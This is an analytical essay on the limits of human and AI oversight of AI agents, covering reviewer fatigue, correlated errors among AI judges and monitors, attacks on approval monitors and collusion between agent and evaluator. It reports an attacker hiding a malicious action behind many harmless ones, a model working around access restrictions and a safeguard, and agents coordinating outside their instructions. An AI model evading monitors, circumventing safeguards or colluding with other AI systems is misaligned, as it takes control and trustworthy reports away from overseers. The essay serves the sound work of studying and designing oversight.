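The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to judge single commands. Reviewers who have longer to examine a finished piece of work might do better, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do. The paper separates three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading code, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

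Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

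Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they fixed it, so a manager could not have used these ratings to pick out the bad reviews.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the automatic checks, but in 23 of these they did only generic things, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the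 evidence and didn't see what it meant.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

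The results depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. They also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the participants had a different job and more time. But both experiments found that people miss most errors when nothing draws attention to them.

Neither experiment measured caseworkers, but the two rates give a sense of how many errors the invented office's caseworker might catch. If she stopped 13.6% of the 360 wrong suspensions that reach her, 451 of the original 500 wrong suspensions would still take effect. If she stopped 39%, 358 would. If the office cancelled every suspension in her queue, only the 140 wrong ones that never reach her would take effect, but it would also cancel 190 sound ones. About two-thirds of the suspensions she reviews are wrong, and knowing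 this could help her do better than the participants, but only if someone tells her.

### A model of reviewer capacity

A natural response to these results is to send people more cases so that fewer dangerous ones slip past unseen. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can make a system less safe. A guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low scores run and escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many cases she has already reviewed:

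r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 cases. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each case, to 60% after 45 cases and 20% after 65, and then stays at 20%.

A guard that escalates few cases lets some dangerous actions run without review. As it escalates more, it misses fewer of them, but the human reviewer gets tired and approves more of the dangerous actions it escalates. Overall safety therefore rises with the escalation rate at first and then falls, a curve Turan calls an inverted U. He ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge.

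| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan modelled reviewers rather than studying real ones. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the inverted U follows from that assumption. The best escalation rates are high partly because two-thirds of the actions in his set were dangerous, so they don't show how often to escalate in ordinary work. He also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, whereas his modelled reviewers start out perfect. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and declined to 5%. Turan assumed a decline too, but two points can't establish the shape of a curve.

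The result also depends on the order of the cases. In the model, routine cases do harm when they come before a dangerous one and use up the reviewer's attention. If she reviewed the cases with the highest risk scores first, adding low-risk cases to the end of her queue could never increase the number of dangerous actions that got through. A benefits office that suspends payments weekly could sort its cases this way with little effort, but sorting is harder when a coding agent is waiting for approval.

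An attacker could use the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones before the attack starts to work.

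### Green's critique of oversight requirements

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He reviews research on automation bias and concludes that neither training nor explanations of the algorithm's output reliably prevent it. Working conditions make oversight even harder, as overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

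His second claim is that the requirement itself does harm. An agency may want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or too controversial to run alone, and a policy that permits it under human oversight makes it seem acceptable. If the oversight doesn't work, the public gets the faulty algorithm and a false sense of security, and the reviewer can be blamed for the algorithm's errors.

Someone could accept that reviewers perform badly and still reject this second claim. A reviewer who catches 39% of errors is better than none if the office would otherwise let every proposal through, and the office can train her and give her more time. The disagreement depends on whether the office would have adopted the system without her. Suppose the managers of the invented office would never have accepted 26,000 wrongful suspensions a year but approved the agent because a caseworker confirms the doubtful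 cases. At a 39% catch rate, more than 18,000 wrongful suspensions a year still take effect. She has prevented some harm, but the managers accepted the rest because she was there. If they would have used the agent anyway, Green's objection is much weaker.

Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Anthropic had similar evidence of human failure and responded by giving most approvals to a classifier. That may be sensible for a coding agent whose user has chosen to run it. A benefits office with a better checker would still have to decide whether it should use the agent to suspend payments at all.

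### Testing the proposed remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They collect remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction but run no tests of their own. Existing measurements are more relevant to some of these remedies than to others.

They suggest breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks to keep reviewers fresh. Anthropic's figures give a rough limit on the benefit. If rotation kept every tester at the early-session rate, they would block about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. The gain would be larger for people who work through hundreds of prompts, since they would otherwise block only 5% for most of the day. Rotation therefore makes sense for long shifts, but even fresh reviewers would still approve about five out of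 six dangerous commands.

Role separation means that the reviewer should not benefit from an approval, as users at OpenAI do when they decide whether their own paused agents may continue. Separation removes the temptation to approve, but the experiments suggest that it isn't enough. Neither Anthropic's testers nor the Python participants needed the code for their own work, and both groups missed most of the errors. A separate reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that an office should pay at least as much attention to whether its reviewers can do the underlying work as to role separation.

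The case for fewer, larger decisions is stronger. Turan's model and the difference between 39% and 3% both support it. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. But 55% of the developers found large changes difficult to review, so bundling decisions can make them harder to check.

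Approving a plan also leaves the execution unchecked. An agent can depart from a good plan, and a person who has approved the plan may be less inclined to check what the agent does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and reports that some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same interviews, add that developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

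Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering pizza, believed a log that listed three added items when the basket contained two. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The test had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

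Another approach is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Such techniques can reduce overreliance, though Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like them less. In the invented office, the caseworker would work out the claimant's monthly income from the payslips before the screen showed her that the tax record "confirms" it. She would have a better chance of noticing that the large sum was back pay, but each case would take her longer, and she already has 550 a week.

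Some of the most encouraging results come from giving reviewers feedback. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did not check more often, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice could explain part of the rise, and any new alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

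Reviewers in an ordinary office rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows which of their approvals were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work, much as Anthropic planted its commands, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. The benefits office could add 20 invented wrong suspensions to the caseworker's queue. If she stopped eight, the office would know only that her catch rate was probably between about 20% and 60%, so it would have to repeat the exercise for several weeks to get a useful estimate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to rate staff even though its purpose was to find out whether the check works.

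## When do several checkers amount to only one?

Suppose the invented benefits office replaces its cascade with three checkers. Each examines all 10,000 proposed suspensions, misses 10% of the wrongful ones and can stop a suspension on its own. If the checkers fail independently, all three miss 0.1% of wrongful suspensions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With 500 wrongful suspensions a week, about one would get through every two weeks.

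Checkers are independent if, when one misses a case, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it. This is hard to achieve. In the case of the claimant with three months of back pay, the agent mistook the large sum in her tax record for a monthly salary, and any checker that reads the same record could make the same mistake.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A second pump in the same room protects a plant if the first one wears out, but a flood would disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail at once for the same reason.

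The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a common cause, which always disables every component, and that the other failures are independent. For three checkers with a miss rate of q:

- chance that all three miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)³

The second term is so small that engineers often drop it. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, omits the term.

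If 30% of the office's misses share a cause (β = 30%), that cause lets 3% of wrongful suspensions past all three checkers, and separate misses that happen to coincide let through only another 0.03%. Together that is about 15 wrongful suspensions a week, 30 times as many as if the checkers' misses were independent. Adding checkers with the same weakness could never bring the number below 15, but reducing β to 10% would bring it down to about five.

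The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, uses the beta-factor model. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models. Those models allow for causes that disable only some components. They would be more realistic for the office too, since a confusing case might mislead two checkers out of three.

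### What each voting rule costs

If each of the three checkers independently flags 5% of sound suspensions by mistake, at least one of them will flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If one objection is enough to stop a suspension, the office would stop 1,355 sound ones a week. It could instead require two objections, or all three.

The table compares these rules, first with independent errors and then with 30% of both kinds of error sharing a cause. All figures are weekly.

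| Objections needed | Wrongful suspensions let through, independent | Wrongful suspensions let through, 30% shared | Sound suspensions stopped, independent | Sound suspensions stopped, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.5 | 15 | 1,355 | 1,105 |
| Two of three | 14 | 22 | 69 | 177 |
| All three | 136 | 113 | 1 | 143 |

Shared errors weaken each rule's main advantage the most. Requiring only one objection no longer keeps misses close to zero, and requiring all three checkers to object no longer keeps false alarms close to zero. If the checkers shared all their errors, every rule would give the same result as a single checker, with 50 misses and 475 false alarms.

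Shared errors also make a stricter rule stop more sound suspensions for each wrongful one it prevents. If errors are independent, letting one objection block a suspension, instead of requiring two, stops about 95 extra sound suspensions for each wrongful one it prevents. If 30% of errors are shared, it stops about 130. An office that assumed independence could therefore choose a stricter rule than it would if it knew the real figures.

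In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested this on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai used half the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require, then tested that number on the other half. They scored the results with a loss that weighted wrong approvals and wrong rejections differently.

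Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Setting the threshold by how much worse one error is than the other, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two errors, which an office can do without measuring any correlation. But the correlations changed the best threshold in 41% of cases.

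Li and Hai also calculated how far a majority vote could improve if a committee grew without limit. In their model, each voter has a hidden score that determines its vote, and the scores have a correlation of ρ. If each voter is right with probability p, which must be above one half, the error rate of an endlessly large committee is:

- Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. The average ρ measured between models from different families was about 0.6. If each model were right 80% of the time, even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Running the same model three times and taking the majority answer hardly helped.

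### Similar mistakes in different models

An office might buy its checkers from different companies in the hope that their errors will be independent. Testing whether they are requires a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because the models are accurate. Counting how often two models agree makes any two good models look alike, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

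Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

- CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to every option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Their chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of zero would mean they agreed no more often than chance. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which matters because a checker that makes a different mistake from the agent's can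 still expose the agent's mistake.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar the errors of 130 models were on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

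The researchers also tested whether similarity affects models that grade other models, known as judges. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Some of the difference was deserved, because the models most similar to a strong judge also tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%.

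Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that such favouritism arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they could not give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

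Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

These correlations can also affect people when the models aren't arranged as a panel. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, fewer than 1% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, because every employer was filling the same job. But an applicant whom one model had misjudged could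 not count on an independent judgement from the next.

### How much a panel is worth

Researchers often express these correlations as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

- n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used this formula on ten judges built from five small open models. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

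In the beta-factor model, a correlation of 0.56 in the benefits office would mean that nearly 60% of misses had a shared cause. About 30 wrongful suspensions a week would get past all three checkers.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, its effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with an effective size of only 1.4. Effective size describes how much the judges' evidence overlaps, so an office also has to consider how good each judge is.

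In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel beat its best member by an insignificant 0.2 percentage points on the original set of sentences, and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two further sets.

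Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so an office could not treat a unanimous verdict as nearly certain.

The amount of overlap also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini in how far their responses deviated on 62 tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because the two papers measured different things, but an office can't assume that either figure holds for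 benefit decisions. People's errors can also overlap with a model's. Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the commands that its classifier had missed.

An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that f

ail together. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which judges with a particular bias were often wrong on the same cases. When they changed 20% of the labels in this way, the ten judges counted as 6.0 independent judges under the formula instead of 3.4, because their votes had become less correlated overall. But only 79% of the decisions supported by at least three-quarters of the judges were right. To prevent this, an office needs to know which checkers fail together as well as how often.

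### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini (2026) built an approval rule around that knowledge in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. In his tests, an AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and twelve monitors checked the payment. Each monitor paired one of four small models with one of three sources of evidence: the invoice, the company's own accounting record or the supplier's web portal. Any one of these sources was enough to check the payment.

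Zanolini attacked the monitors to make them approve frauds or block correct payments. The wrong approvals were limited to monitors that read the same source, so all four monitors reading the invoice might approve a fraud while the other eight did not. The wrong refusals occurred among monitors reading different sources and depended mainly on which model a monitor used.

It is difficult to choose a safe number of votes. Four monitors could wrongly approve the same fraud, so a simple count would have to require at least five approvals. But some attacks made eight to ten monitors refuse a correct payment, leaving only two to four approvals, so this threshold would block it. Zanolini's rule instead approves a payment if the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources, so two approvals can be enough. It does not approve a payment if the only support comes from four monitors that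 relied on the same invoice.

He fixed the hypothesis and the criteria for success in advance, then tested the rule on new payments and new attacks. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been accurate in training, blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. Simple majority voting blocked 57.1% of correct payments. Many of the payments were under attack, so these percentages are much higher than an office should expect in ordinary use.

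A second planned test failed. Zanolini had predicted that in every attack on correct payments, the monitors that still approved would draw on at least two sources between them. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors refuse, and the remaining two had both read only the invoice, so his rule blocked the correct payment. A looser rule would not have helped, because any rule that accepted those two approvals would also approve a fraudulent payment when the invoice was false. He concluded that no rule for combining these twelve monitors could withstand every attack he had measured.

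He repaired the system by adding a fixed rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the accounting record. The attack did not affect it, so the approvals again covered two sources. With the rule engine included, the source-counting rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote count blocked 5.8%. The program would still give the wrong answer if the accounting record were wrong.

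The evidence comes from one researcher and one kind of invented payment. The advantage also disappeared with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, where a simple vote of two out of three worked just as well. The attacks almost never made either model block a payment unless its own source was false. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources had been structured records, three rule engines could have replaced the AI monitors. Models are useful when a check involves reading a letter or judging whether a payment makes sense.

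In the invented back-pay case, the evaluator and the caseworker both relied on the tax record, so the second check added no new source. The office could refuse to suspend a benefit unless two independent records showed that the claimant's income was too high, but it would have to choose those records carefully. Her bank statement would show the same large deposit and seem to confirm the mistake. A payslip that labelled the money as arrears would reveal the mistake, even though the information in both the payslip and the tax record comes from her employer.

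### Reliance on other checkers

Adding checkers can also change how carefully everyone works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, because a single cause might defeat all the guards, each guard might try less hard knowing others were on duty, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

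In the benefits office, the checkers may share a source, the caseworker may trust the evaluator, and the managers may accept a less accurate agent, as Ben Green warned.

The office can calculate how much reliance it would take for three checkers to be worse than one. Suppose a checker working alone would miss 10% of wrongful suspensions. If the three fail independently, relying on one another would have to raise each checker's miss rate above 46% before the group did worse. If 30% of misses share a cause, that threshold falls to about 30%. The human reviewers in the software experiments missed far more than 30%, but those experiments did not measure how much of this came from relying on other checks.

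Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms can outweigh the benefit of extra guards, but not how often they do so at real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted that adding guards could cause problems and suggested others, such as weakening the guards' sense of belonging to a team. But he replied that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan's argument showed only that plants should think carefully about how many to use.

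Bunn's reply is persuasive for the office because the office can design some of the independence it needs. It can give each checker a different record and have all of them, not only the caseworker, decide before they see anyone else's verdict. This would reduce shared errors and the temptation to rely on each other's work.

To test whether the design worked, the office can then send the same 100 invented wrongful suspensions through all three checkers. If each checker missed 10% independently, the chance that two or more cases got past all three would be less than 1 in 200. If 30% of each checker's misses came from a cause common to all three, the chance would be about 80%.

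## What changes when parts of the system pursue goals?

Checkers that read the same record can all miss the same wrongful suspension, even though none of them is trying to let it through. This weakness does not change when an office looks for it. But a goal-directed component chooses its actions based on how much they advance some outcome, so its behaviour can change in response to the checks.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that holds back water is not an agent, because it would lie in the same place whatever the water did.

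In the invented benefits office, a rule that flags every income above a fixed sum will pick out the same files whether or not anyone acts on the flags. The AI agent is less predictable if its supplier trains it to maximise the number of suspensions that take effect. Once flags begin to delay suspensions, further training will favour proposals that draw fewer flags, some because they are better founded and others because they only appear to be.

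People can describe almost anything as if it had a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system meaningfully has one depends on a reference point that somebody has to choose. The office can leave that question open, but it needs to know whether a component's behaviour changes when the checks change. It can look for this by changing a threshold and comparing the agent's proposals before and after.

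### The agent under oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on its staff's use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction on outside access and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

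The model had two conflicting instructions and very persistently followed the wrong one. Nothing in this case suggests a hostile aim. In another case, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a safeguard that blocked the attempt. It described this openly in its comments to the user, so anyone reading them would have understood what was happening, but a check on single actions did not catch it.

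Simply retrying makes an agent more likely to get past a check, because each attempt is another chance. An agent that also learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

An agent can also reach a bad outcome without running into any restriction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she might have approved each refusal on its own.

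### Judging the whole trajectory

OpenAI concluded from its cases that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. It paused the model and added trajectory-level monitoring, which evaluates a whole sequence of actions by where it leads.

Suppose the invented office also lets its agent write to claimants. The agent asks a woman for a missing document and sends the letter to the address on her form, although she moved last month and her new address is elsewhere in the file. It sets the shortest deadline the rules allow, records that she did not reply, and proposes a suspension. The rules permit every step, but a monitor that judges the whole sequence might detect that the agent caused the missed deadline it used to justify the suspension.

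Averages over single steps can hide such sequences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both the share of steps that break a rule and the share of episodes that contain a breach. If one step in 1,000 breaks a rule and an episode has 500 steps, breaches that occur at random will affect about 39% of episodes. At the same rate per step, breaches that come in runs of 50 will affect only 1% of episodes, but those episodes may be disastrous.

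There is also some evidence that later steps change how a judge rates earlier ones. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model scored 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories by how much each contributed to the task. Showing the judge the immediate result of an action as well moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, and showing it the full trajectory moved them by 3.30. Opening a microwave, for example, scored low until the judge saw the agent heat a mug in it. The experiment measured contribution to a task, not danger, but a monitor faces a similar difficulty, because copying a file may be harmless or serious depending on where the copy goes.

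A monitor that waits until the session ends has the most information but acts too late. OpenAI's monitor works during the session, so it must sometimes judge from an incomplete record. Long records also take time to read. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use tasks, compares judges that receive the whole record at once with judges that use tools to search it. A judge that searches doesn't have to read everything, but it must work out which parts matter.

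OpenAI's account of the effect is encouraging but contains no figures. Its staff recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so its low severity rating may be partly due to luck. The replays were also not exact repeats, because the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

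OpenAI also said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. By then the company had trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and it still limited who could use the model. The improvement could have come from any of these changes.

### What a monitor is rewarded for

A monitor or evaluator can have a goal too, usually derived from the score developers use to train or select it. An obvious score is accuracy, the share of cases the monitor gets right. The invented office's monitor misses 50 wrong suspensions and flags 1,900 sound ones, so it gets 8,050 of 10,000 cases right, or 80.5%. A monitor that never flagged anything would get 9,500 right, or 95%, so training on accuracy alone would reward a monitor for not flagging cases.

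The contractor that runs the evaluator might instead train it to predict the caseworker's decisions, since the office has thousands of those on file. If she stops 39% of the 360 wrong suspensions that reach her, as the Python participants did with silent defects, she confirms about 220. Training would then penalize the evaluator for correctly flagging those 220, which would teach it to repeat her mistakes.

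A model trained on a score doesn't necessarily pursue that score once it is in use. It may just have acquired a habit of leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models judging AI output have shown leniency towards output that is, or resembles, their own. Either way, the office misses errors. Recalibrating the threshold may correct a stable habit, but a model that pursues a score may adapt to the new threshold.

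### Tirole's model of a silent supervisor

Economists were studying supervisors with a reason to keep quiet long before anyone used AI to supervise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a three-level hierarchy, a model he published in final form in 1986. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes it, and a principal at the top relies on the supervisor's report. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults.

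If nobody can pay the engineer secretly, a fixed salary solves the problem. The engineer has nothing to gain from lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But a bad report costs the worker money, so the worker has a reason to bribe the engineer to stay silent, and an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting.

For a supervisor who can hide evidence but not invent it, honest reporting requires:

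- B + pF > L

B is the bonus for reporting a fault. L is what the agent would lose if the fault were reported, so it is also the most the agent would offer for silence. The chance that someone discovers the deal is p, and F is what the supervisor would then lose.

In the invented office, suppose the agent's supplier pays a $1,000 penalty for each wrongful suspension that the evaluator's contractor reports. With no bonus for reporting and no risk of discovery, a secret payment of $50 would be enough to keep the contractor quiet. To outbid the supplier, the office would have to offer a bonus of more than $1,000 per report. If an auditor had a 10% chance of discovering the deal and the contractor would then lose $6,000, the contractor's expected loss would be $600, so a bonus just above $400 would be enough.

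The office could instead cut the penalty to $500. The risk of discovery would then be enough by itself to deter collusion, but the supplier would have half as much reason to improve its agent. Tirole expected organisations to make this kind of compromise. Strong rewards and penalties give people something to collude over, so organisations limit them and rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

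A bonus fails altogether if the contractor can also invent errors. If we ignore the risk of discovery, the two firms together gain most by reporting nothing and sharing the saved penalties when the bonus is below $1,000, and by reporting every suspension as wrongful and sharing the surplus when it is above $1,000. The office learns nothing in either case. Tirole's own example has the same result, and the principal would not bother to hire the supervisor. The principal can avoid this result by tying pay to an outcome that the supervisor and agent don't control. For the office, that could be the number of suspensions that claimants later overturn on appeal.

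Tirole argued that secret deals rarely involve money, because money is too easy to use as evidence. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on French state organisations, where foremen covered for their workers and got a quieter workshop in return. He also gave the example of defence contractors hiring civil servants they had dealt with. Such favours depend on trust built up over time, so he saw job rotation and outside consultants as ways to prevent them. Tirole acknowledged that much of this evidence is casual observation.

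A supervisor can also accept a favour in return for not checking at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model. It finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. If each check took an expert an hour, the evaluator's contractor would be harder to trust not to accept a favour for skipping checks.

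### What carries over to AI

Tirole's model applies directly to the firms in the invented office, because they can bribe each other, but their AI components don't need a bribe. If the agent and the evaluator are copies of one model, or if their developers rewarded both in training for the number of suspensions that take effect, the evaluator may pass a bad proposal because doing so advances an aim they share. An auditor then has no payment to find, and the office can't prevent the problem by outbidding a bribe. Rotation doesn't help either, since a new copy has the same training as the one it replaces.

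Threats and bonuses may also work differently on AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that realigning an agent's incentives requires knowing what "motivates" it, or assuming that it responds to incentives as people do. Experiments on agents that make market decisions, reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), give a reason to doubt that assumption. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring their behaviour, their reasoning or both generally made collusion only slightly less severe, and in one condition it got worse. In Tirole's model, these warnings correspond to a higher chance of discovery.

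Baum and colleagues keep the terms "principal" and "agent" but drop the assumption that the AI agent has competing interests that incentives could align with the principal's. They replace it with misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions that depart from what the principal set out, whatever their cause. This seems right for most current cases, including OpenAI's model with its two sets of instructions, but it may understate the problem when several agents act together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated outside their instructions during the July attack on Hugging Face.

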